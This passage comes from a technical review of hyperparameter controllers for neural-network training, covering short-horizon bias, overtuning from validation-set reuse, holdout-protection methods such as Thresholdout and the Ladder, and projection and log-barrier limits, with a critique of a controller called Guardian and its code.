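The bias needs both noise and uneven curvature. On a quadratic without noise, the greedy choice of learning rate and momentum is optimal for every horizon, and in the experiment the two schedules matched. With noise but only one direction, Wu and colleagues proved that the best learning rate for gradient descent without momentum is

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\theta_t^2]}{h\,(\mathbb{E}[\theta_t^2] + \sigma^2)}$$

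whatever the length of the run. This is also the greedy choice. The rate falls as the weights get close to the minimum, where noise makes up more of each gradient. The result extends to many directions if they all have the same curvature and noise, since no direction then lags behind the others. Neural-network training usually has both noise and uneven curvature. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger batches, or optimizers that even out the curvature, might make short horizons safe.

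#### Experiments on neural networks

In an experiment on MNIST, a separate learning-rate schedule was tuned for each of four horizons (100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps), and each schedule was then used to train a small network for 20,000 steps. The 100-step schedule led to a final training loss more than a thousand times that of the 20,000-step schedule. Classification error differed less, but the 1,000-step schedule still led to noticeably worse test error than the longer ones.

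They also report that the decay exponent $\beta$ differed by more than a factor of 100 between the shortest and longest horizons. Part of this difference comes from the schedule's formula, which divides the initial rate by $(1+t/5000)^\beta$. Halving the rate within 100 steps takes a $\beta$ of about 35, while halving it over 20,000 steps takes about 0.43. The final training loss is therefore better evidence of harm than the exponent.

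In a second set of experiments, closer to what a controller does, Wu and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and momentum during training on MNIST and CIFAR-10, looking five steps ahead. From widely different starting points, the method quickly cut the learning rate to very small values, and training fell behind a run with a hand-tuned constant rate. When they used a single mini-batch for all five steps, which removes the noise, the rates became so large that training was unstable. The 2017 controller's reward also uses one mini-batch, but for a single step.

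These experiments followed exact derivatives of the training loss, whereas a controller learns by trial and error. Wu and colleagues chose a thorough method so that they could attribute any failure to the objective. In early trials, a less thorough method sometimes got stuck at settings that happened to work well. They warn against relying on this, because a better tuning method would then make the trained model worse. The same could happen to a controller like Guardian, which optimizes only the next reward. Adding a baseline would help it learn, but it might then learn a short-sighted policy. None of these studies tested attention temperature, so we don't know whether it has a similar bias.

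### Longer runs and longer horizons

Population-based training shows a similar problem over hundreds of millions of steps. It trains many copies of a model with different hyperparameters and regularly replaces the worst copies with slightly altered clones of the best. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) used it to tune the learning rate and an exploration setting for simulated robots. The researchers trained 32 copies and replaced the worst quarter every million steps. For comparison, they also ran a random search, training 32 copies with fixed settings and reporting the best. Higher scores are better.

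| Task | Random search, 50M steps | Population-based, 50M | Random search, 1B steps | Population-based, 1B | Several frequencies, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

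On Walker2D, population-based training was well ahead at 50 million steps and then barely improved. Doulazmi and colleagues' explanation, which is close to Wu and colleagues', is that lowering the learning rate often improves the score straight away, so copies with low rates replace the others.

Repeated cloning is another cause, because it makes the copies too similar. On some tasks this alone was enough for population-based training to fall behind, even with all hyperparameters fixed. On HalfCheetah and Walker2D, however, cloning with fixed hyperparameters beat independent runs, and tuning the hyperparameters made the results worse, which points to the short-sighted choice of settings as the cause on those tasks.

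Their remedy, shown in the last column, divides the copies into four groups, which select every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps. If a copy in a slower group does better than one in a faster group, it can replace it, passing on both its weights and its hyperparameters. If the faster copy does better, the slower group takes only its weights, so it doesn't pick up settings that worked only in the short term. Using one slow frequency for all the copies also helped on most tasks, but the best frequency varied by task.

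In *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning*, Flennerhag, Schroecker and colleagues (2021) found a way to look further ahead. The standard gradient-based method trains for $K$ steps, measures the loss and differentiates back through those steps to adjust the hyperparameters. Their method trains for a few more steps, uses the resulting model as a target, and adjusts the hyperparameters so that the first $K$ steps would have come closer to it. It saves computation by not differentiating through the extra steps.

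They tested this on an agent that tunes its own hyperparameters while learning to play 57 Atari games. The median score rose from about 350% of a human reference score to about 610%. They attribute roughly 30% of the gain to looking further ahead, and the rest to changes in how the method measures distance and scales its steps. But in a simple grid world where the rewards kept changing, looking too far ahead stopped the agent from adapting efficiently.

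Tuning for the whole run is possible on small problems. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) differentiates through an entire CIFAR-10 training run. Starting from a constant learning rate, it finds a schedule that performs as well as one found by grid search over standard schedules. For longer runs, tuning over a larger part of the run may not be enough. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) uses short runs to choose the length of the warm-up (the initial period when the learning rate rises) for 128,000-step runs. Extending the short runs from 20,000 to 64,000 steps did not steadily improve the choice.

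A tuning method also needs practice with the later stages of training. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) argues that restarting every practice run from random weights spends too much effort on early steps, so its method resumes some runs from saved states. The 2017 controller could have this problem too, since its training regularly resets the trainee to its initial weights.

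### Matching the reward to the evaluation

A designer can also derive the reward from the evaluation metric. Van der Schelling and colleagues did this for a policy that chooses which optimizer to run next. They wanted low losses after few evaluations of the objective, so they used the area under a curve of the best loss so far, plotted against the number of evaluations on a logarithmic scale.

Let $h(s)$ be the best loss so far, rescaled to run from 1 at the start to 0 at the optimum. Let $\nu(s)$ be the number of evaluations used, $\nu_{\max}$ the budget and $\Lambda(s)$ the area so far. The potential is

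$$\Phi(s) = \Lambda(s) + h(s)\big[\log(1+\nu_{\max}) - \log(1+\nu(s))\big]$$

The potential $\Phi$ is the total area under the curve that the run would end with if it never improved again. The reward for each decision is the fall in $\Phi$, divided by $\log(1+\nu_{\max})$. Without discounting, the rewards add up to 1 minus the average height of the curve. This potential supplies the entire reward and so defines the goal, unlike a shaping bonus, which does not change the ranking of policies.

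With a budget of 999 evaluations, the base-10 logarithmic scale runs from 0 to 3. If $h$ drops from 1 to 0.5 after nine evaluations, $\Phi$ falls from 3 to 2 and the reward is 1/3. The same drop earns 1/6 after 99 evaluations and nothing on the last evaluation. A run that gets halfway after nine evaluations and then stalls therefore earns the same reward as one that makes no progress until evaluation 99 and then solves the problem completely. In training, a discount of 0.9999 per iteration favours early progress slightly more.

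The policy still learned to explore first. On a two-dimensional function with many local minima, it ran an evolution strategy to find the right region and then switched to L-BFGS, a fast gradient-based method. It reached the target losses sooner than any single optimizer in its portfolio. On two benchmark suites where choosing well among the optimizers brought little benefit, the policy only matched a random schedule.

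Van der Schelling and colleagues didn't train the policy with a different reward, so we can't tell how much this one contributed. The reward would also need some adapting for a hyperparameter controller, because the rescaling uses the lowest possible loss, which is known for benchmark functions but not for a trainee's validation loss.

#### Five rewards for one controller

Guo, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Selection*, compared five rewards for their controller, RL-DAS. RL-DAS switches between three evolutionary algorithms about every 2,500 evaluations, within a budget of 200,000. A run stops early if it solves the problem. All five rewards use the lowest objective value found so far, so the controller can't gain reward by raising the value and lowering it again.

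The table shows results on ten-dimensional problems: Bent Cigar, which every version solved, Schwefel, and a mixture of ten problem types.

| Reward for each decision | Bent Cigar, evaluations used | Schwefel, cost reduction | Mixture, cost reduction | Mixture, evaluations used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in cost, relative to the initial cost | 134,500 | 85.79% | 93.65% | 192,400 |
| Drop in cost, relative to the previous cost | 103,500 | 85.73% | 93.56% | 188,600 |
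| 1 for any drop | 136,000 | 85.46% | 93.52% | 192,100 |
| 1 for a drop of more than 2.5% | 135,900 | 83.96% | 93.07% | 194,100 |
| First reward times budget ÷ evaluations used | 112,700 | 85.97% | 93.94% | 190,300 |

Guo and colleagues chose the last reward. They point out that the first one is the same for fast and slow convergence, so it gives the controller no incentive to converge quickly. The results on Bent Cigar support this, since the speed factor cut the number of evaluations by 16%.

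The apparent gain in solution quality is less convincing. On Schwefel, nearly every run used the full budget, so the speed factor was 1 and the first and last rewards were almost identical. The results under these two rewards still differ by 0.18 percentage points, and by 0.27 and 0.38 points on two other problem types where the same is true. Chance differences between training runs probably explain these gaps and could also explain the 0.29-point difference on the mixture. Guo and colleagues' significance tests compare test runs, so they don't account for variation between training runs.

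The second reward was the fastest on both Bent Cigar and the mixture, though with slightly lower quality on the mixture. It was probably faster because it gives the same reward for halving a tiny objective value as for halving a large one, so the controller still has an incentive to finish when the problem is nearly solved. The two rewards that give a fixed 1 ignore how far an improvement exceeds the threshold. Several small drops can therefore bring more reward than one large drop, which may be why these rewards did worse on Schwefel and the mixture.

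### When fast progress is the goal

A short-horizon reward suits some tasks. In few-shot learning, a model has to adapt to a new task from a handful of examples, so the real run is also short. Van der Schelling and colleagues were considering engineering design, where each evaluation may require a computationally demanding simulation. In Flennerhag and colleagues' grid world, the good and bad items swap places every 100,000 steps, so there is no final model to reward.

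Training a language model on an uncertain budget is a harder case, because a schedule that ends well can have a high validation loss halfway through. *Anytime Pretraining* (2026) compares cosine schedules, which lower the learning rate along a cosine curve, for budgets from 1 to 32 times a standard amount of training data for the model's size. Midway through training, runs tuned for the longer budgets had substantially higher validation loss than runs tuned to end at that point. Rewarding a controller for low mid-run loss could therefore teach it to avoid such schedules, even if they led to the best final model.

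If the designer doesn't know when training will stop, the reward should give some weight to mid-run losses. The designer could weight each loss by the estimated probability that training stops at that point.

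## Tuning repeatedly against the same validation set

Bonus terms and short horizons can mislead a controller even when the validation loss measures the trainee's quality perfectly. The validation loss also contains some noise, because it is an average over a limited number of examples. One score from an unused validation set is a fair estimate of performance on new data. The estimate gets worse as more choices depend on the same examples, because each choice tends to favour settings that suit those examples by chance.

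### The best of many scores

Suppose an engineer tries $n$ settings that are all equally good. Each validation score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The engineer keeps the best score, which overstates the true quality by about $s\sqrt{2\ln n}$.

This formula is an upper bound, and the proof is short. Let $M$ be the largest of the noise terms $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$. For any positive number $u$,

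$$e^{u\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \le \mathbb{E}\big[e^{uM}\big] \le \sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\big[e^{uZ_i}\big] = n\,e^{u^2s^2/2}$$

Taking logarithms gives $\mathbb{E}[M] \le (\ln n)/u + us^2/2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $u = \sqrt{2\ln n}/s$, where it equals $s\sqrt{2\ln n}$.

For a classifier that gets 90% of 10,000 validation images right, $s$ is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/10{,}000}$, or 0.3 percentage points. The table compares the true average excess of the best score with the value the formula gives.

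| Settings tried | Average excess (points) | Formula (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 1.12 |

The formula overestimates the excess by a factor of two for two settings and by about 15% for 1,000. The excess grows slowly with the number of settings but depends strongly on the amount of data. With 1,000 images instead of 10,000, every figure would be about three times as large.

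All the settings here are equally good, so the inflated score does no harm. Harm comes when a worse setting outscores a better one by luck. If one of 100 settings is really 0.5 points better than the other 99, it fails to get the top score about three-quarters of the time.

Real comparisons are usually less noisy than this, since the engineer scores every setting on the same images. If two trainees misclassify mostly the same images, most of the noise cancels in the difference between their scores. But engineers often make more choices than they count. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2025) points out that informal experiments with data preparation are also a form of tuning, and that people often fail to account for them when they evaluate the model.

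### When later choices depend on earlier scores

The excess grows this slowly only if the engineer chooses the settings before seeing any scores. In that case, as Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, explain, the probability that any of $n$ validation losses is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

$$2n\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 m}$$

where $m$ is the number of validation examples and every loss is between 0 and 1. The bound no longer holds if earlier scores influence which model comes next. On a competition leaderboard that reports every score, the error can then grow in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$ instead of $\sqrt{\ln n}$.

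A controller's rewards influence its later actions, so the faster growth could apply to it. In an invented run with 100 decisions, each decision has two options that are equally good on new data, but the validation set happens to favour one of them by a small random amount, and these amounts add up over the run. If the validation score has standard deviation $s$ across random schedules, an engineer who scores 1,000 random schedules and keeps the best gets an excess of about $3.2s$.

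A learner can extract more information from the same 1,000 scores. For each of the 100 decisions, it compares the average scores of the schedules that used each of the two options, then builds a new schedule from the options with the higher averages. That schedule scores about $7.6s$ too high, although it is no better on new data than any of the others. REINFORCE accumulates information in a similar way, since it weights each random draw by the reward that followed.

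This example is close to a worst case. Real options differ in quality, and a controller will tend to find the better one if the difference is large compared with the noise. A small policy network also applies one rule to every decision instead of learning 100 separate answers. Guardian's policy, for instance, takes only four numbers as input, so it has less scope to fit noise than the learner in the example.

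### Overtuning

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, define overtuning formally. At any point in a search, the incumbent is the configuration with the best validation score so far. Let $c_t$ be the incumbent after $t$ trials and $\text{test}(c)$ the true error of configuration $c$ on new data. Overtuning is then

$$\text{ot}_t = \text{test}(c_t) - \min_{t' \le t}\,\text{test}(c_{t'})$$

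This is how much worse the current incumbent is than the best incumbent so far. To compare different tasks, they divide it by the largest improvement that any incumbent made over the first configuration:

$$\text{relative overtuning} = \frac{\text{ot}_t}{\text{test}(c_1) - \min_{t' \le t}\,\text{test}(c_{t'})}$$

Here is an invented search with three incumbents:

| Incumbent | Validation error | Test error |
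|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 31% |
| Second | 26% | 27% |
| Third | 25% | 29% |

The overtuning is 2 points and the relative overtuning is 0.5, so the search has lost half its progress. If the third test error were 33%, the relative overtuning would be 1.5. Schneider and colleagues call values above 1 severe, because the search has ended with a worse configuration than it started with.

They distinguish overtuning from meta-overfitting, which is the gap between an incumbent's test error and its validation error. The second incumbent has a gap of 1 point but was still the right choice at the time.

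#### How common it is

Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven published collections of tuning runs, which used random search or a fixed grid and covered many datasets and learning algorithms. About 60% of the runs showed no overtuning, 70% had relative overtuning below 0.1, and 10% had severe overtuning. One collection had almost no overtuning, while two had some in more than half of their runs and severe overtuning in more than 15%.

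These percentages leave out the 38.5% of runs in which the test score improved by less than 0.001, because dividing by such a small number makes the ratio unstable. Some of the omitted runs may have been among the worst. For instance, if the first configuration was the best of all the incumbents, the later ones were all worse, but the relative measure is undefined.

#### What raises the risk

To find the causes, Schneider and colleagues fitted statistical models to 14,400 random-search runs of 500 trials each. The odds of overtuning rose with the number of trials and then levelled off. The odds were about half as high with 5,000 observations as with 500. Overtuning was more likely with flexible models. The odds for CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, were about five times those for a regularized linear model.

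Tuning on log loss (another name for cross-entropy) had 25% higher odds of some overtuning than tuning on accuracy, but where overtuning occurred, its relative size was less than half as large. This is mildly good news for controllers like Guardian that receive a cross-entropy reward.

A smaller comparison included two Bayesian optimizers, which learn from earlier scores. Their odds of overtuning were 9% and 21% higher than random search's, but its typical size was about a quarter smaller, probably because these methods are also better at finding good settings.

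In a 2025 study of 64 datasets, Schröder et al. separated two causes of inflated validation scores, which were selecting the highest-scoring configuration and the optimizer adapting to the validation data. A larger validation set reduced the inflation from selection, but the inflation from adaptation could persist. The Bayesian optimizer's scores were more inflated than those of random search, but its test results were also slightly better.

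### How large the effect is for neural networks

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, October 2026) measured how much an engineer gains by tuning on the test set, using 36,000 models trained on two image benchmarks and three language benchmarks. Each run trained 30 random configurations, then selected the one with the highest validation accuracy and the one with the highest test accuracy. The difference between their test accuracies is the gain from tuning on the test set.

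On CIFAR-10, the average benefit ranged from 0.08 to 0.18 points across networks. It was largest on RTE, a language task with only 2,767 examples in total, at 1.26 to 2.81 points. In 35 of the 40 combinations of network and benchmark, the benefit was smaller than the standard deviation between repeated runs. When Fregonara and colleagues tuned every network on the test set, the top-ranked network on each of the five benchmarks stayed the same.

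These results suggest that picking the best of 30 settings does little damage unless the dataset is small. They are less informative about controllers, because random search ignores earlier scores. Fregonara and colleagues say that methods that reuse earlier results could produce larger gaps.

Agbaria (2026) tested an adaptive method, a Bayesian sampler, in the Leiden University bachelor's thesis *Meta-overfitting and Overtuning of Small Language Models Binary Classification Task Fine-tuning*. Agbaria ran 480 searches of 30 trials each on four language models with 2 to 33 million parameters. Average overtuning reached about 0.04 points of accuracy on a sentiment task and 0.28 points on BoolQ, a reading task with about a seventh as much data. Overtuning was higher with the Bayesian sampler than with random search.

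The direction of these results is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The data did not meet the assumptions of the thesis's significance tests, and some of the models barely learned their task. The measure is also biased upward. Overtuning can't be negative, so noise in the test scores makes the average positive even if no real overtuning occurs. A BoolQ test score has a standard error of about 0.8 points, and although much of that noise cancels between similar models, the remainder could still account for much of the 0.28. The larger reanalysis has the same bias because it also estimated test errors from finite samples.

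### The argument from compression

Researchers have reused some public benchmarks for years with surprisingly little overfitting. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) suggests that this is because successful training strategies have short descriptions, which leave little room for information about particular validation examples.

They tested the idea with three instances of a Claude language model. The first, the explorer, repeatedly edited a training script, trained a model and received its validation score. The second read the record of this search and compressed the best strategy into a short prompt. The third, the reproducer, received only the prompt, the training data and some starter code, and trained a new model. If the new model does as well as the explorer's, whatever the explorer learned from the validation set must have fitted into the prompt.

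In one case, the explorer developed a 12-layer language model with about 30 non-default choices. Reproducers matched its performance with a 16-token prompt specifying settings such as the optimizer and batch size. An 8-token prompt left out the batch size and two details of the architecture, and performance fell sharply. Across eight tasks, reproducers with 32-token prompts beat the explorer's score or came within 5% of it at 38 of 41 points in the searches.

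#### Why a short description limits overfitting

Suppose the validation data can affect the final model only through a message from a fixed list $\mathcal{M}$. Then at most $|\mathcal{M}|$ models are possible, however the search chose among them, and the bound for models chosen in advance applies to the whole list. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the validation loss of every model on the list is within

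$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)}{2m}}$$

of its true loss.

We can apply this to a controller that chooses between two learning rates at each of 100 decisions. If the random seeds are fixed in advance, the sequence of choices determines the trainee, so $|\mathcal{M}| = 2^{100}$. With 10,000 validation examples and 95% confidence, the measured classification error is within 6.0 points of the true error, no matter how many earlier runs the controller learned from. For an engineer who picks one of 100 prewritten schedules, the limit is 2.0 points. Letting the controller act at every step therefore weakens the guarantee but doesn't make it useless.

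#### What the argument assumes

The prompt must be the only route from the validation data to the reproducer. If the language model saw the validation examples during its original training, it could use them even if the prompt didn't mention them. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule this out, but they point out that the explorer improved gradually instead of starting with its best model, and that very short prompts failed.

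The guarantee also covers only the reproducer's model, not the explorer's. It is loose, allowing an error of about 14 points for a 16-token prompt, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples. It also requires a loss between 0 and 1, and the language-modelling score in the 16-token example does not meet that condition. The evidence for low dependence on the benchmark therefore comes mostly from experiments showing that reproduction works.

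To check that compression would fail when it should, Bertran and colleagues gave explorers direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximize the score by any means. At 38 of 102 points in these searches, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on separate data. Reproducers with 128-token prompts failed to match the explorer's score at all 38 points, and at only 6 of the other 64. The test catches blatant cheating well, but they did not design it to detect every subtle form of overfitting.

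The results may not carry over to a small controller. A language model can use general knowledge of machine learning to propose large, sensible changes, whereas a policy-gradient controller makes many small adjustments guided only by its reward. But an engineer could apply the same test by replacing the controller's schedule with a simple curve, defined by three or four numbers, and training again. If the improvement remains, it probably doesn't depend on noise in the validation set. The learning-rate schedules from 2019 look promising here because most had a simple shape.

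### Protecting the validation set

#### Reshuffling and cross-validation

The most direct remedy is to score each setting on fresh data, but that uses up examples quickly. Reshuffling instead draws a new random split into training and validation data for each trial. A setting can't keep benefiting from one lucky split, although a single trial can still score well by chance. Cross-validation divides the data into, say, five parts, trains five models that each leave out a different part, and averages their scores on the parts they left out. This reduces the noise but requires about five times as much training.

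*On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (Buturović, 2026) compared cross-validation and reshuffling with a fixed split, using a Bayesian optimizer. It mainly measured the gap between the winning configuration's validation score and its later test score, where 1 is a perfect score. On chest X-rays, cross-validation reduced this gap by 0.116 relative to a fixed split with 100 images, but by only 0.012 with 3,000. Reshuffling produced a larger gap than a fixed split in 11 of 12 medical comparisons. The final models performed about equally well under all three methods, except in some of the smallest samples.

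A larger gap doesn't necessarily mean a worse choice. In Schneider and colleagues' data, reshuffling slightly increased overtuning on average. But with a single validation split and ROC AUC, a ranking-based score, it reduced the odds of overtuning by about 23% and led to better final configurations, even though the winning validation scores were more inflated. An engineer who wants a less inflated estimate should therefore avoid reshuffling, while one who only wants a good configuration may sometimes benefit from it.

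These studies tuned settings that stay fixed during training. A controller that adjusts settings during a run can't safely reshuffle the data mid-run, because the trainee may already have memorized examples that move from training to validation. The engineer would have to reshuffle between runs and restart the trainee from its initial weights. Cross-validation would mean training five trainees side by side under the same controller and averaging their rewards.

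#### A separate set for the controller

An engineer can also split the held-out data in two, using one part for the controller's reward and the other to choose which weights to save. If the loss falls on the first part while rising on the second, the controller is probably fitting noise. The split detects the problem but doesn't prevent it, and the second part becomes less reliable as more decisions depend on it.

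Reserving a separate selection set makes the reward noisier, since halving the number of examples increases the noise by about 41%. Schneider and colleagues cite Lévesque's 2018 study of classifiers on 118 datasets, in which reserving such a set made the final models worse.

The 2019 learning-rate experiments used a partial version with a learned controller, keeping a test set for the final measurement but no separate set for choosing weights. Guardian's reported results don't even include a test score.

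#### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed a way to answer many questions from one held-out set. Its algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a model's average score on the training data with its average on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training average, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out examples. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the held-out average with random noise added.

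This allows the number of questions to grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that the number of times the two averages differ grows no faster than the square of that size. Dwork and colleagues proved the guarantee for scores between 0 and 1 and illustrated it with a synthetic experiment, not with a learned controller.

The method works poorly for a controller. A trainee that makes many passes over a small dataset will usually have a much lower loss on its training data than on the validation data, so most queries would use up the limited budget and return a noisy answer. When the two losses are close, the reward is based on the training loss, which the controller can lower by overfitting. Suppose the threshold is 0.04, the training loss is 0.40 and the validation loss is 0.42. If an action changes these to 0.39 and 0.425, the gap is still below the threshold, so the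 reward improves even though the validation loss got worse.

#### The Ladder

The Ladder reports a new score only when it is clearly better than the previous best. Blum and Hardt designed it for competition leaderboards. With a step size of 0.01, it would respond to four invented submissions as follows:

| Validation loss | Reported loss | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0.312 | 0.31 | First submission, rounded |
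| 0.308 | 0.31 | Not better by more than 0.01 |
| 0.293 | 0.29 | Clear improvement, rounded |
| 0.330 | 0.29 | No improvement |

Participants never see small fluctuations, so they can't exploit them. Blum and Hardt proved that after $n$ submissions scored on $m$ examples, the reported loss differs from the best true loss so far by at most a constant times $(\ln(nm)/m)^{1/3}$. For 1,000 submissions and 10,000 examples, the term without the constant is 0.12, so the guarantee is weak unless the validation set is very large. The Ladder did better in practice. It stayed accurate under a deliberate attack that badly distorted an ordinary leaderboard, and on real submissions from one competition its ranking did not differ significantly from the original.

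Under the Ladder, participants learn nothing from a submission that fails to set a record. This is a serious drawback for a controller that receives a reward after every decision. To keep the guarantee, the record has to carry over from one training run to the next. Each new trainee starts with a high loss, so the controller would receive the same reward for good and bad actions until late in the run. The Ladder fits better with one final score per run, but a single score makes credit assignment harder.

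Bertran and colleagues tried a stricter version with their language-model agent, which learned only whether each new model had beaten the record. On all eight tasks, its final models did at least as well on separate data as those of an agent that saw exact scores. On the five classification tasks, with at most 50 submissions and seven records, the guaranteed margin of error was between about 0.6 and 2.5 points. Their agent submitted complete models and often chose between quite different strategies, whose effects were large enough to show up in a yes-or-no answer. A controller that moves an attention temperature by 0.03 at a time would rarely produce such a clear difference.

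## Limiting the hyperparameter's range: projection and barriers

Designers can improve a controller's reward by fixing its formula, lengthening its horizon or protecting its validation data. They can also leave the reward alone and limit the values the hyperparameter may take. Limits work even against random drift and reward flaws nobody has noticed, but how much they help depends on where the designer sets them.

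### Projection

Projection moves a value that has left its allowed range back to the nearest allowed value. For a range from $a$ to $b$, the formula is

$$\Pi(x) = \min\big(\max(x, a),\, b\big)$$

A controller that follows the slope $g_k$ of its reward with step size $\alpha$ then updates the hyperparameter by

$$\tau_{k+1} = \Pi(\tau_k + \alpha g_k)$$

Programmers usually call this clamping or clipping.

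If the bonus in the quadratic example is a steeper $2\tau$ and the intended objective is still $J = -(\tau-1)^2$, the reward peaks at $\tau = 2$, where $J = -1.00$. With an upper limit of 1.6 on $\tau$, the controller stops at 1.6, where $J = -0.36$. Projection prevents almost two thirds of the loss in $J$, and the designer doesn't have to know that the bonus exists.

With the original bonus of $0.4\tau$, the reward peaks at 1.2, which is inside the range, so projection does nothing and $J$ still falls to −0.04. An upper limit of 1.0 would prevent all the damage from either bonus, but a designer who knew that 1.0 was best would have little need for a controller.

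#### Values held at the edge

Under the steeper bonus, projection holds the hyperparameter at its limit of 1.6. The slope of the reward there is 0.8, so a controller with a step size of 0.1 moves the hyperparameter to 1.68 at each update, and projection returns it to 1.6.

A value that stays at its limit is a useful warning that the reward would still rise outside the range. The bonus may be faulty, or the designer may have made the range too narrow. The designer can help distinguish the two by training with fixed values of 1.5 and 1.6 and comparing the results on fresh data. In the example, 1.5 is better ($J = -0.25$), so the fault is in the reward.

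Suppose a policy draws the hyperparameter from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the program clamps the draws but not the mean. The mean can then rise well past the limit of 1.6, since a higher mean makes draws below 1.6 rarer. At a mean of 2.0, fewer than one draw in 30,000 falls below 1.6. Nearly every action is then clamped to 1.6 and earns the same reward, so the rewards would give the controller almost no sign if lower values became better later in the run. Clamping the mean as well avoids this.

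### The log barrier

A barrier is a penalty that grows as a value nears the edge of its allowed range. The most common kind uses a logarithm. For an upper limit of 1.6, the designer adds

$$\mu \ln(1.6 - \tau)$$

to the reward, where $\mu$ is the weight of the barrier. This term falls towards minus infinity as $\tau$ approaches 1.6. Its slope is $-\mu/(1.6-\tau)$, so it pushes $\tau$ down everywhere in the range, and harder near the limit.

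With the bonus of $0.4\tau$, the slope of the full reward is zero when

$$2(1.2-\tau)(1.6-\tau) = \mu$$

| Barrier weight $\mu$ | Peak of the reward | $J$ at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | −0.040 |
| 0.16 | 1.05 | −0.003 |
| 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| 0.40 | 0.91 | −0.008 |

The barrier helps where projection did nothing. A weight of 0.24 removes the damage completely, but only because it happens to match this bonus. For a bonus of $b\tau$, a weight of $0.6b$ puts the peak at 1.0, so the steeper bonus would need a weight of 1.2. With a weight of 0.24, the steeper bonus would still move the peak to 1.40. Without a bonus, the same barrier would move the peak from 1.0 down to 0.84 and make the model worse.

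A barrier is thus a shaping term. It penalizes the controller at every decision based on the current value of $\tau$, so it isn't potential-based and can change the ranking of policies. This means it can correct a faulty reward, but it can also spoil a good one. A potential-based version would leave the ranking unchanged, so it wouldn't correct the bonus.

### Guardian's limits

Atri writes that Guardian projects the attention temperature to a range from 0.3 to a maximum "with a soft barrier". The printed controller code does this in three steps:

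1. It adds the controller's proposed change to the current temperature.
2. It calculates the overshoot, which is the amount by which the result exceeds the maximum, or zero if it doesn't.
3. It subtracts 10% of the overshoot, then clamps the result to the range.

The maximum is 1.6 by default, and the printed model code doesn't change it. The soft barrier has no effect, because it subtracts only a tenth of any overshoot and the clamp then removes the rest. For example, if a step takes the temperature from 1.59 to 1.63, the overshoot is 0.03. The subtraction gives 1.627, which the clamp lowers to 1.6. Without the subtraction, the clamp would lower 1.63 to 1.6 as well.

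A mechanism that acts only after the temperature has crossed the limit is not a barrier in the mathematical sense. The hard clamp alone provides the projection that Atri's convergence proof requires.

#### Two different lower limits

The lower limit has a more important problem. The controller can lower the stored temperature to 0.3, but the attention code clamps it to a minimum of 0.6 before using it. Stored values of 0.3, 0.45 and 0.6 therefore have the same effect on the model.

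The reported starting temperature is 0.68, less than three typical steps above 0.6, so a policy that merely drifted would often end up below 0.6. There, rewards no longer depend on what the controller does to the temperature, so the controller can't learn from them how to adjust it. From 0.3, the controller would need about ten typical steps upwards before the model changed at all. The ordinary optimizer can't raise the temperature either, because the clamp also makes the gradient of the stored temperature zero.

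The code records the stored temperature, not the one the attention layers use, so a plot could show Guardian adjusting the temperature between 0.3 and 0.6 while the model's attention stayed the same.

This also weakens Atri's explanation of why Guardian avoids over-tightening. Going from 0.68 to 0.6 strengthens the attention bias by only 13%, and the attention code prevents any further increase. If the experiments used this code, the clamp would have limited over-tightening under any reward. Using the same minimum in both places would remove the dead zone, and lowering that shared minimum would show whether the reward can prevent over-tightening by itself.

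### Log barriers in policy optimization

Researchers have mostly studied barriers in a harder setting than a hyperparameter's range. In constrained reinforcement learning, a policy has to earn as much reward as possible while keeping other quantities, such as a safety score, above set thresholds. Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, maximize

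$$B(\theta) = V_0(\theta) + \eta\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log V_i(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights, $V_0$ is its expected reward, and each $V_i$ is its margin above a threshold. The barrier weight is $\eta$.

The barrier alone doesn't stop a policy from crossing a threshold, because a large step can carry the policy past it. *CSPO* (2026) notes a related trade-off in interior-point policy optimization, an earlier method that adds a log barrier to PPO. Fitting the barrier more closely to the hard limit also makes its gradient steeper near that limit.

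In the quadratic example, take the bonus of $2\tau$, a small barrier weight of 0.01 and a step size of 0.1. A controller that starts at 1.5 moves to 1.59, back to 1.572, and then to 1.622, which is past the limit, where the logarithm is undefined.

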